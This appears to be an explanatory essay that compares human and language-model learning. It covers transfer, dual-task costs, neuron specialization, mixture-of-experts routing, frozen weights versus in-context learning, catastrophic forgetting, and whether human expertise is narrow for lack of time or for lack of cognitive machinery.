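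People and models can also fail at different parts of the same task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes they have already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. The models always had the record. The best models matched or beat people when the game was in text, but several scored close to zero on a harder version with images. People mainly had trouble remembering their moves, while the models had trouble using the record.

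These are all tests of how a model uses its input after training. Human working memory also limits learning, because a person has to keep several ideas in mind to see what they have in common. Training has no equivalent limit of about four items. The program uses the whole passage to compute an adjustment to each weight, even if the passage is badly organized, although a confusing passage may still teach less than a clear one. Cognitive load is therefore a poor reason to expect little transfer from training, but a better reason to expect mistakes when a model has to apply what it learned to a long, disorderly input.

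### Two tasks at once

Drivers react more slowly while talking on the phone. A common explanation is that driving and talking compete for the same limited mental resources, and the multiple demand network is a plausible place for this competition. A transformer has no obvious equivalent of this bottleneck, since each layer can process many kinds of information in parallel. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that models whose prompts mix examples of several tasks can solve those tasks simultaneously.

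But a second task can still reduce a model's accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues had models do a second task alongside each problem, accuracy on analogies fell from 45% to between 39% and 41%, depending on the task. On math problems, counting keywords reduced accuracy from 88% to 82%, while remembering three words made no difference.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports a much larger drop. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 93% of single math problems, but only 27% when the problems came in threes and the model also had to follow a formatting rule. Part of the drop must come from the longer task, because a model that solves 93% of single problems would solve only about 80% of groups of three if errors are independent and all three answers must be right. The formatting rule may account for much of the remaining gap, but two other models kept 61% to 78% in similar tests, which is close to what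 the longer task alone could explain.

Dai and Fan ran a more careful test on two models, repeating each measurement five times. In one model, following a chain of pointers cut counting capacity to 67% of normal. In the other, a rule for recoloring a grid cut it to 81%, but a control text of the same length cut it to 91%, and the difference between the two could be chance. None of the other second tasks had a clear effect beyond the controls. Networks can therefore still lose capacity when they do two tasks at once, but the loss varies a great deal, and the loss in humans is a poor guide to its size.

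### Specialized parts inside networks

All this treats a network as one shared system, but networks also develop specialized parts. Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron in the feed-forward networks contributed to the answer:

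contribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × effect of that activity on the answer

Researchers picked the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with the values from alternative problems, and measured accuracy on every other task. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

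| Domain of the disabled neurons | Tasks | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The 25.9-point loss mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the loss would be about 19 points, still much more than the loss in other domains. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else. That suggests the finer divisions come with the ability to reason and don't merely reflect different vocabulary.

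However, these specialized domains still overlap. The top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9%, and those for tasks in different domains by 3.0%. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce. Each test also left the other 99.9% of neurons working, and disabling some units can harm an ability without revealing all the units it needs (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, 2025).

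The number of disabled units matters too. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 0.5% of units most active in grammar reduced accuracy on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Disabling 5% of units reduced accuracy by 15.17% for the grammar units and 12.72% for random units, so the damage was barely selective. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with other thresholds up to 5%. They acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested against recordings of brain activity, so the match with brain networks is partly an assumption.

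### Mixture-of-experts models

Some developers divide the network into separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) say in *RouterInterp* that such models may use only 2% to 15% of their weights for a given token. If one expert handled law and another biology, training on law would mostly not affect the weights used for biology, and transfer between the two subjects might be as weak as it is in people.

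Experts don't seem to divide the work this way. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that three models relied on most in nine subject areas, including mathematics, law and biology. The number of these experts that two areas shared, divided by the number that at least one of the two areas relied on, averaged about 0.87. In a model that picks eight experts at a time, two areas would on average share about seven of their top eight.

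Lasy and colleagues found specialization at a finer scale. For each expert, they took the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them into clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one cluster. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. Each expert apparently handles a scattered collection of small patterns. Routing saves computation, but a forecaster has little reason to expect it to isolate subjects from one another.

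### Which differences change a forecast

A model's exact memory for its input changes what we should expect when the user supplies the relevant material. A person may not think of a story she read an hour ago, while a model with the story in its input can at least refer to it. But this memory disappears with the input, so it is little help in predicting whether fine-tuning on one task will improve another.

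Shared weights and a single error signal matter more for that question, and they make it unsafe to assume that transfer will average near zero, as it does in human training experiments. Specialization makes some effects more likely than others. If a developer fine-tunes a model on computer code, its arithmetic and logic should change more than its judgment of people's feelings, because code shares more of its important neurons with arithmetic and logic. We can't tell from this overlap whether the change will be an improvement.

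## Lifelong plasticity, frozen weights and in-context learning

A person's synapses keep changing throughout her life, but developers stop changing a model's weights before they release it. Researchers who study human transfer assume that the learner keeps what she learns. If a chess lesson on Monday helps a child with a mathematics test on Friday, that is because the lesson changed her brain. A model may retain nothing on Friday of what it learned on Monday, depending on whether the learning changed its weights.

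### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

We can write a model as p(y | x; θ), the probability it gives to an output y when its input is x and its weights are θ. Its answers can improve through a change in either θ or x.

In-weights learning changes θ. Fine-tuning on a data set D repeats the step

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ; D)

many times, where L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises and η is the step size. The model then uses the new weights for every later input, whether or not the input mentions anything in D.

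In-context learning leaves θ alone and adds some material c to the input. What the model has learned from c is the difference between

p(y | c, x; θ) and p(y | x; θ)

When the context is removed, its effect on a model with frozen weights disappears completely. If a user tells a model that her clinic closes on Wednesdays, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but in the next one it may suggest a Wednesday appointment.

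*CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models learn from their input, reserves "in-context learning" for picking up a pattern from examples and uses "context learning" for taking in new knowledge. Both leave the weights unchanged, so what the model learns lasts only as long as it stays in the context.

Models acquire the ability to learn in context during training, and further training can weaken it. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a predictor that relies on the weights and one that relies on the input. The paper identifies properties of the training data that make in-context learning appear and later fade. It also produces similar behavior in a large language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts.

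Psychologists divide human learning in a similar way. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) reviews the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and the neocortex absorbs them slowly. According to the theory, the brain replays older experiences while it learns new ones, so the neocortex receives a mixture of both.

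The context seems to correspond to the hippocampus and the weights to the cortex, since a model can use a fact in its input after one reading but usually needs many training steps to store one in its weights. However, a hippocampal memory outlasts the conversation in which it formed and helps the cortex learn, while the contents of a model's context reach its weights only if somebody trains it further. The division between fast and slow systems is also less sharp in people. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on how AI systems might keep improving throughout their existence, points out that synapses change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime and that memory for events can operate within a minute or over much longer periods.

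### A person with amnesia and a notebook

A closer human counterpart to a released model may be someone who can no longer form memories of new facts and events. For example, an accountant who lost the hippocampus on both sides of her brain to an illness could still speak, calculate and remember the tax code as it stood before she fell ill. She could also follow a client's explanation while it lasted. An hour later she wouldn't remember the client, so she would keep a notebook and read it every morning.

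When a new rule about home offices comes into force, the accountant writes it in her notebook and applies it correctly for years. Skill is harder to write down. After 500 tax returns, a colleague has a feeling for which figures look wrong, but he couldn't put much of it into words. Her notebook contains only what she noticed and thought worth recording, and it helps only if she thinks of the right page. Many of Gick and Holyoak's participants had read the story of the general and still didn't think of it when they saw the tumor problem. She could likewise miss a note filed under restaurants when her client runs a hotel.

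Comparing a model with frozen weights to a patient with amnesia makes the model look better than it is in one respect, because such patients can still learn some skills. Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in 1953, improved over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. A model with frozen weights doesn't improve gradually in this way.

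In other respects, the comparison understates what the model can do. It can attend to every word of a long notebook at once, while the accountant can hold only a few items in working memory. A developer can also train the next version of the model on the notebook, but nobody can write the accountant's notes directly into her cortex.

### Why learning one task damages another

Developers could let a model keep learning in its weights after release. One reason for caution is that new learning can damage what a network learned before. Researchers call this interference, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

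A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces the squared error.

1. Task A presents the input (1, 0) and requires an output of 1. Training raises w₁ to 1. It leaves w₂ at 0, because w₂ has no effect on the output for this input.
2. Task B presents the input (1, 1) and requires an output of 0. The network gives 1. Both weights affect the output equally, so training lowers both by the same amount until the output is 0, at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5.
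3. Task A returns. The network now gives 0.5 instead of 1.

The gradient for task B contains no information about task A. Training on B lowers w₁ because that reduces the error on B. Weights of 1 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would find them. If the input for task B had been (0, 1), training could have changed only w₂, and performance on task A would not have changed.

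The same mechanism produces transfer. After a small step of size η on task B, the loss on task A changes by approximately

ΔL_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses. When they point in similar directions, practising B also improves A. When they point in opposite directions it makes A worse, and when they are perpendicular it has almost no effect. Once the network has mastered A, g_A is close to zero, so the harm starts small and grows as the weights move away.

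Several remedies follow from this picture. Replay mixes stored examples of A into the training on B. Elastic weight consolidation instead adds a penalty for moving the weights that A needs:

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on A, Fᵢ estimates how much A depends on that weight, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the example, A depends only on w₁, so the penalty keeps w₁ at 1 and training lowers w₂ to −1. Brains may protect old learning in a similar way. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield describe research in which mice learned two unrelated tasks, such as running forwards and backwards. The mice grew new dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive connections, and kept many of them for life.

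### One task at a time

People can learn tasks in sequence without the collapse in performance seen in simple networks. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) asked about 200 adults to decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Participants had to learn by trial and error that a tree's leafiness determined whether it would grow in one garden, and its branchiness in the other.

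Each participant had 200 practice trials per garden. One group finished all the trials for one garden before starting the other, a second switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every two trials, and a fourth switched at random. All four groups then took a test that switched between the gardens at random and gave no feedback.

The group that had practised one garden at a time did best, about half a standard deviation ahead of the random group and 0.8 standard deviations ahead of the group that changed gardens every two trials. It did better than both even on test trials where the garden had just changed, although it had experienced only one change in practice. People who had practised in random order tended to apply a single compromise rule to both gardens, while the one-at-a-time group kept the two rules apart.

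Flesch and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks on the task. With random mixing, the networks quickly reached ceiling on both gardens. With one garden at a time, their performance dropped to chance after each switch.

The human advantage has limits. In another experiment, each garden's rule combined leafiness and branchiness in a way that people can't easily put into words. The four groups scored about equally, although the one-at-a-time group still separated the rules better. Studies of sports, translation and mathematics have found that mixing tasks helps. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues found that practising one task at a time improved transfer between similar tasks, but only when people learned a conceptual task before a spatial one. Flesch and colleagues also tested people straight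 after training, so their results are weak evidence about memory over years.

The networks also started from random weights, whereas the participants had been looking at trees all their lives. The participants who already tended to sort the pictures by leafiness and branchiness gained the most from practising one garden at a time. To give a network similar prior knowledge, Flesch and colleagues trained it to compress and reconstruct pictures of trees before it learned the gardens. This reduced forgetting when the network learned the gardens in sequence, but did not eliminate it. So part of the difference between people and networks came from prior learning, and pretrained language models start with a great deal of it.

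Another part may come from how brains separate tasks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* adds a mechanism in which a cue for the current task suppresses the other task's units. Training then changes fewer of the weights the other task needs. The cue also carries over from recent trials, so frequent switching blurs it. This would explain why people did worse when the gardens alternated.

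### Transfer and interference in people and networks

A more recent experiment found that people and networks are more alike. Holton and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, analyzed 305 people who learned where fictional plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Within a task, every plant's winter location was the same angle away from its summer location, for example 90° clockwise. Participants learned six plants (task A), then six new ones (task B), and then returned to the original six without feedback on the winter locations. Nobody told them that the task had changed. The angle in task B matched task A for the Same group, differed by 30° for the Near group and differed by 180° for the Far group.

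Networks in the Near condition learned task B quickly because they reused their internal code for task A, but when they returned to task A, they applied B's angle to A's plants. Networks in the Far condition learned B more slowly and developed a separate code for it, perpendicular to the code for A. They performed task A as well as before when they returned to it.

People showed the same pattern in a milder form. The Near group carried over more from task A to task B than the Far group, by 0.78 standard deviations in the original sample and 1.10 in a replication. When they returned to task A, the Near group was also more likely to use B's angle, by 0.53 standard deviations. This last comparison leaves out people who failed to learn task B, 21 of 101 in the Near group and 7 of 101 in the Far group. Some of the 21 may have kept using A's angle, in which case including them would shrink the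 difference.

The averages also hide two kinds of learner. Of the 80 people left in the Near group, 38 mostly used B's angle when they returned to task A, and 42 went back to A's. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters. They compared both with networks that differed in the size of their initial weights. In what researchers call the rich regime, a network starts with small weights and has to build a compact code that reflects the rule. In the lazy regime, it starts with large weights, so it can rely on its random initial connections and treat each plant more separately.

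| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy on switching to task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

An accuracy of 1 means an exact answer, and guessing gives about 0.5. Lumpers lost about 11° of precision when they switched to task B, while splitters lost about 38°. Lumpers were also better at working out a location they had not been shown. But they were worse at remembering summer locations, which followed no rule, and at recalling whether a plant came from the first or second half of the experiment (76% correct, against 90% for splitters).

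Changing the initial weights shifted all three measures in the table in the same direction as the difference between the human groups. The probability of using B's angle on returning to task A also rose, from 0.20 in lazy networks to 1.0 in rich ones. The differences between networks don't match the human differences in size, though, and brains have no direct counterpart to the scale of a network's initial weights. The networks were simple and linear, and the human session lasted about 35 minutes. Holton and colleagues also tried networks with replay, elastic weight consolidation and separate modules, but none resembled the splitters as closely as the lazy networks did.

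*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) used the plant task to compare a network that had a single pool of units with one that had a separate pool for each task. With large initial weights, the two networks behaved much alike. With small initial weights, only the divided network developed overlapping codes for similar tasks and separate codes for dissimilar ones. The experimenters routed each task to its own module, but a system in use would have to work out which task it was facing.

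These results give some support to the sharing premise. In both people and networks, reusing old knowledge for a similar task speeds up learning but puts the old knowledge at risk. A forecaster should therefore watch for damage to a model's existing abilities when a developer fine-tunes it on a task similar but not identical to one it already does. The size of the damage in a 35-minute human experiment can't be used to estimate its size in a model.

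### Forgetting in large models

The networks in these experiments were tiny. Developers train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* attributes their resistance to forgetting largely to scale and pretraining. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, so g_A · g_B is closer to zero. Pretrained networks forget less than networks that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with size. Even when performance on an old task collapses, the earlier layers often preserve the relevant information, and retraining the output layers can recover the skill fairly easily.

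The essay identifies cumulative learning as the greater weakness. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may deepen her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they can't necessarily learn an entirely new field as efficiently and reliably as one would hope given that experience.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

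How far a model can apply a fact depends partly on whether the fact is stored in its weights or its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information through finetuning and in context. In one test, the model learned about fictional celebrities from sentences that gave the name before the description. It then had to choose which of four names fitted a description, so guessing would score 25%.

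The model was right nearly every time when the whole data set was in its input, but wrong nearly every time after fine-tuning, because it then tended to give names that had appeared as answers in training. *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which introduced this data set, had found that fine-tuned models assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

Other tests showed smaller gaps. Fine-tuning on 69 syllogisms about made-up things gave results above chance, though in-context learning did much better. In-context learning was moderately better on the largest data set, which described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with invented words in place of the real ones. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of the relations, possibly because other facts in the documents pointed to the reversed statement. When the documents gave only one fact about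 a category, the model had difficulty with questions about that category whichever way it had learned.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model draw inferences from the documents, including reversals, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model improved and in many cases did better than in-context learning. They tested only one model, mostly with nonsense words, but several other models also fail to reverse fine-tuned facts.

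A model that recalls a fact perfectly may still be unable to use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models (1 to 8 billion weights) on biomedical and academic facts that were new to the models. Two-step questions required a model to combine two of these facts, for example that a certain gene is active in embryos and that a certain drug targets that gene. Shared-item questions asked what two things had in common. The table shows results averaged over the six models.

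| Facts | Direct recall | Shared-item questions | Two-step questions | Two-step questions after moving the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 99% | 81% | 12% | 44% |
| Academic | 98% | 97% | 6% | 25% |

For the last column, Dai and colleagues copied the model's internal vector for the subject of the question from one layer to another, without adding any information. The improvement suggests that fine-tuning often stored the fact in layers that the model did not use for reasoning. The figures are upper limits, because they picked the layers that worked best. They also devised a training method that encourages the model to make the fact available in its middle layers. This method nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in one family of models.

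Transformers don't always generalize more broadly from information in context than from information in their weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers tended to judge new cases by their overall similarity to examples in the context, but to apply rules when generalizing from what they had learned in their weights. Large models pretrained on language relied more on rules in context. This tendency may therefore come from the text they trained on rather than the transformer architecture.

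Updating the weights while a model works has had mixed results. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes a procedure that reduced the loss on a document by 5% to 20% in models with standard attention. But the updated models retrieved nothing on eight benchmarks of long documents and knowledge. Writing facts into the weights this way stored the format of the text and broke the model's reasoning. Training a small set of added weights to act on a conclusion the model had already reached left its reasoning intact and worked as well as keeping the conclusion in the context.

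### What deployed systems do

In 2026, most chat services compensate for frozen weights by saving notes about a user and adding them to the input of later conversations. Other services search a store of documents for material relevant to the current question.

Developers have also made inputs much longer. DeepSeek designed its V4 models to handle a million tokens, or about 750,000 words at three quarters of a word per token. A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in that many in just over five weeks, and about 200 times as many in twenty years. Models don't necessarily make better use of longer inputs, though. Wang and Sun showed that old values in an input can interfere with a model's recall of the latest ones.

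Developers have practical reasons to keep weights frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and any outside sign-off apply to a model's exact weights, so they no longer cover the model once its weights change. The paper proposes limiting weight updates so that the released file stays unchanged. Updating the weights separately for each user would also be expensive.

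Researchers are trying to help agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) learn from experience without changing their weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn this way from feedback during deployment. On some tasks, an agent that had failed all four attempts mostly succeeded once it had a store of saved material, but on others it still failed every time.

Another approach, context distillation, moves what a model learned in context into its weights. The developer trains the model to answer without the context c as it would have answered with it, adjusting the new weights θ′ until p(y | x; θ′) is close to p(y | c, x; θ) for many questions x, where θ are the original weights. What the model learned can then outlast the context, but nobody can do this for every conversation, and each update may interfere with earlier learning.

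### Transfer over a working life

Human transfer builds up because a person keeps learning for decades. A nurse's second year on a ward starts from what she learned in her first, and even small gains can add up over a career. Transfer from a model's work after release doesn't accumulate in this way. If a model works out how a company's billing system behaves, it can apply that knowledge to related problems while the knowledge remains in its context, perhaps more flexibly than after fine-tuning. In a new context, it starts again from the same weights and lacks that knowledge unless it can read notes or has been trained further.

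A forecaster who expects a model to improve at a job through experience therefore needs to know what the system saves. Notes can carry facts and explicit procedures but may miss the skill that the accountant's colleague had trouble putting into words. Sutskever's brilliant fifteen-year-old, a system that learns each job after release, would need some way to retain such skills. With only frozen weights and notes, it would always have to consult instructions, like a new employee.

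Unlike employers of people, developers can collect the experience of thousands of copies of a model and train the next version on all of it. A single model could then build on far more work than any person does in a lifetime. How much of that experience would transfer to new tasks depends on the quality of the training data. Work by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that developers would do better to train on the inferences a model can draw from its experience as well as on the record of what happened.

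## Is human expertise narrow for lack of time or lack of machinery?

People go on learning for decades, yet most become expert in one field or a few. One explanation is that each field takes years of practice, so a lifetime has time for only a few. The other is that the brain may lack the machinery to hold many fields at an expert level, or to reuse enough of one field when it learns the next.

Forecasters need to know which explanation is right, because a model trains on more than anyone could read in a lifetime. If people are narrow only for lack of time, their narrowness is poor evidence about models. If they are narrow because learning rarely carries over between fields, networks may have the same limit, in which case more training would extend their abilities only to the fields it covers.

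### The hours in a life

Someone who is awake 16 hours a day for 50 years has 292,000 waking hours. At 10,000 hours per skill, the amount of practice Sutskever gave his imagined contest programmer, she could master 29 skills by doing nothing else. If she practiced 40 hours a week with two weeks off a year, she would have 100,000 hours, enough for ten skills.

The famous 10,000-hour figure is an average, and individuals vary widely in how much practice they need. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, trace the figure to a study in which K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues asked musicians how much they had practised alone. The most accomplished reported an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, and Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* turned this average into a "magic number". Players at a Buenos Aires chess club who became masters reported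 needing from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to do so.

| Hours per skill | Skills in 292,000 waking hours | Skills in 100,000 working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3,016 (fastest chess master) | 96 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 10 |
| 23,608 (slowest chess master) | 12 | 4 |

Even the slowest master has time for four skills in a working life, and few people manage that many.

Hambrick and colleagues also report their own meta-analysis of 88 studies of deliberate practice, which they define as structured activity designed to improve performance. Differences in practice explained 14% of the variance in performance between people. The share was highest in games (24%), music (23%) and sports (20%), and far lower in education (5%) and the professions (1%).

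Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, largely because a teacher had not supervised most of the practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* likewise objects that the meta-analysis relied on a general description in the 1993 study of musicians and ignored its actual definition. Ericsson and Harwell later pooled 14 of the studies and concluded that practice explains 61% of the variance, after a correction for unreliable measurement:

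r_c = r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r is the observed correlation between practice and performance, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. Ericsson and Harwell had r = 0.54. With reliabilities of 0.60 for practice and 0.80 for performance, r_c is 0.78, so practice explains 61% of the variance in performance. But Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. If it is 0.80, the share falls to 46%.

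These percentages concern why one person outperforms another, not how many hours anyone needs. Hambrick and colleagues describe a student who went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training. If everyone in a study had trained for exactly 200 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if nobody could have improved without it. So a low percentage doesn't undermine the time explanation, but the spread among chess players makes any estimate of how many skills a person could learn in a lifetime very rough.

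### How long a model's reading would take

A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words, at three quarters of a word per token. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 750 million hours, or roughly 86,000 years without sleep. That is about 2,600 times the waking hours in the 50 years above.

If a specialty such as tax law makes up one ten-thousandth of the training text, a person would need 75,000 hours to read its share. If nine tenths of that repeats other passages, 7,500 hours of distinct reading remain, which is still close to the 10,000 hours popularly associated with expertise. A network could therefore get as much reading as an expert in thousands of specialties without transferring anything between them.

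Reading is not practice, and a person would learn far more than a network does from a single reading of a textbook. The conversion measures how much exposure a model gets, but not how much skill a person would gain from the same exposure.

### Three limits on human learners

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence comes from limits that machines need not share.

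Time is the most obvious limit on human learning. A person has to learn everything in well under a million hours, and must learn some things, such as how to recognize a tiger, from very few examples. The amount of data a developer can use to train a neural network depends mostly on the budget. Griffiths calculates that the text used to train GPT-3 would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. Because people can't get more data, they need strong inductive biases, which are whatever a learner brings to the data that favors one conclusion over another. He suggests that evolution supplied many of these.

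People also have a fixed amount of computation, since each has one brain. Griffiths thinks this limit is why they break problems into parts and reuse solutions they already have. Computers have found the shortest solution to every scrambled Rubik's cube, which never takes more than 20 moves, but storing the answers takes a very large table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, and their methods fit in a booklet.

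The last limit is communication. People rely on teaching, language and writing because they can't copy what they know into someone else's brain the way a developer can copy what one system has learned directly into another.

Of these limits, limited time fits the time explanation, and limited computation fits the machinery explanation, though only loosely. If a small brain has to economize by reusing solutions, people should be good at transfer, but the training experiments found very little transfer between distant tasks. Perhaps people mostly reuse solutions within a field or between closely related tasks, as the common-elements theory predicts.

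Limited communication suggests another reason why human expertise is narrow. Griffiths notes that division of labor lets some people specialize and so learn from more data. A town with one surgeon and one lawyer probably gets better surgery and better law than a town where two people each do both. So people may stop at one field because specializing gives better results, even if they have the time and ability to master three. The number of fields people master is therefore a poor measure of how many they could master.

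### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a learner has T hours, a first field takes h hours, and earlier learning saves a fraction s of those hours in each later field. The number of fields she can master is

n = 1 + (T − h) / (h(1 − s))

Suppose a person has T = 100,000 hours for learning, her first field takes h = 10,000 hours, and reusing what she has learned saves a fraction s of those hours on each later field. She masters 10 fields if s is zero, 19 if s is 0.5 and 91 if s is 0.9. Her total time and her machinery for reuse both affect the number of fields, so both can limit the same person. If she ran out of storage, however, extra hours would not help.

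| | Time is short | Little carries over | Storage is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed for a second field | No more than for the first | About the same as for a beginner | More than for the first, or the first field decays |
| Ample practice in every field | Expert in all | Expert in all | Expert in only some |
| Practice in one field, none in a distant one | No prediction | Little skill in the distant one | No prediction |

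The middle row shows why researchers can't distinguish between the first two columns by studying a learner with ample practice in everything. They have to withhold practice in some field and see what happens.

### Learning a second field

Chemistry students usually arrive with some mathematics, so they can be used to test whether knowing one subject speeds up learning another. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* fits a learning curve for each student in a general chemistry course. The students differed widely in what they knew at the start, with the middle half answering between 54% and 69% of first questions correctly, but they learned at about the same rate. According to the paper's full title, that rate was largely independent of mathematics.

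Preparation therefore seems to give a head start without making each hour of study more productive. Students who know more also show no sign of learning more slowly, as they would if they were running out of storage. But these students were beginners in chemistry, and a storage limit might appear only after decades of learning.

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than athletes who only reached national class, and had practised other sports more. On average they had played two other sports over nine years. Nobel laureates in the sciences had also worked and studied more widely than scientists who won only national awards. The differences in breadth were moderate, at 0.51 standard deviations in athletics,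 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music. Among junior athletes, by contrast, the best had specialized more.

If skill depended only on hours of practice in a sport, time spent on other sports should make an athlete worse at her own. Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why this effect doesn't appear among the very best athletes: people who try several fields may be more likely to find one that suits them, varied learning may make later learning more effective, and breadth may reduce risks such as burnout and injury. Only the second involves transfer.

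Aptitude could produce the same pattern. An unusually gifted swimmer needs fewer hours in the pool to reach the top, so she has more time for gymnastics, which then looks like a cause of her success. Güllich and colleagues argue that statistical artifacts such as a limited range of performance don't explain their results, but differences in aptitude are hard to rule out without random assignment.

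Playing two other sports doesn't require mastering them. People who master distant fields are rare, but Emanuel Lasker was one. He was world chess champion for 27 years and also proved a theorem in algebra that is still named after him. His case shows that one brain can master two distant fields, but we can't tell from it whether chess helped him learn algebra faster, because nobody knows how long the algebra would have taken him without chess.

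### How much learning rates differ

If people learned at very different speeds, some could fit many more fields into a life than others. In 2023 Koedinger and colleagues reported that they don't. Their data, which Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, reanalyzed, came from educational software and covered 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students. The model predicts whether a student will answer correctly on the first try:

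log-odds of success = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

T is the number of earlier attempts at the skill. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an overall level θ, an adjustment θᵢ for the student and an adjustment βₖ for the skill. The second bracket is the learning rate, which also has an overall level and adjustments for the student and the skill.

A typical student began at about 65% correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. Students at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed 13 attempts, and those at the 75th needed 4. Students at the 25th percentile of learning rate needed 8 attempts, and those at the 75th needed 7. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found similar results with over 15,000 students in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*.

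Lee and colleagues refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated variation in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the variation in initial knowledge barely changed. In datasets that they could split into short and long records, the short records sometimes gave estimates many times the original. The estimates depend on record length partly because some tutoring software moves students on once they master a skill, so fast learners leave short records. Learning also slows with practice, so a straight line fitted to a long record is flatter than one fitted to a short record. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, adds that the measure leaves out what students learn from the lesson before their first attempt.

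Learning rates probably vary more than Koedinger and colleagues claimed, but a gap of two attempts would still be small compared with the gap of nine in initial knowledge. Similarly, *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports that across four experiments nobody was consistently better than others at picking up sequences of movements without trying to, although the same people differed reliably in working memory.

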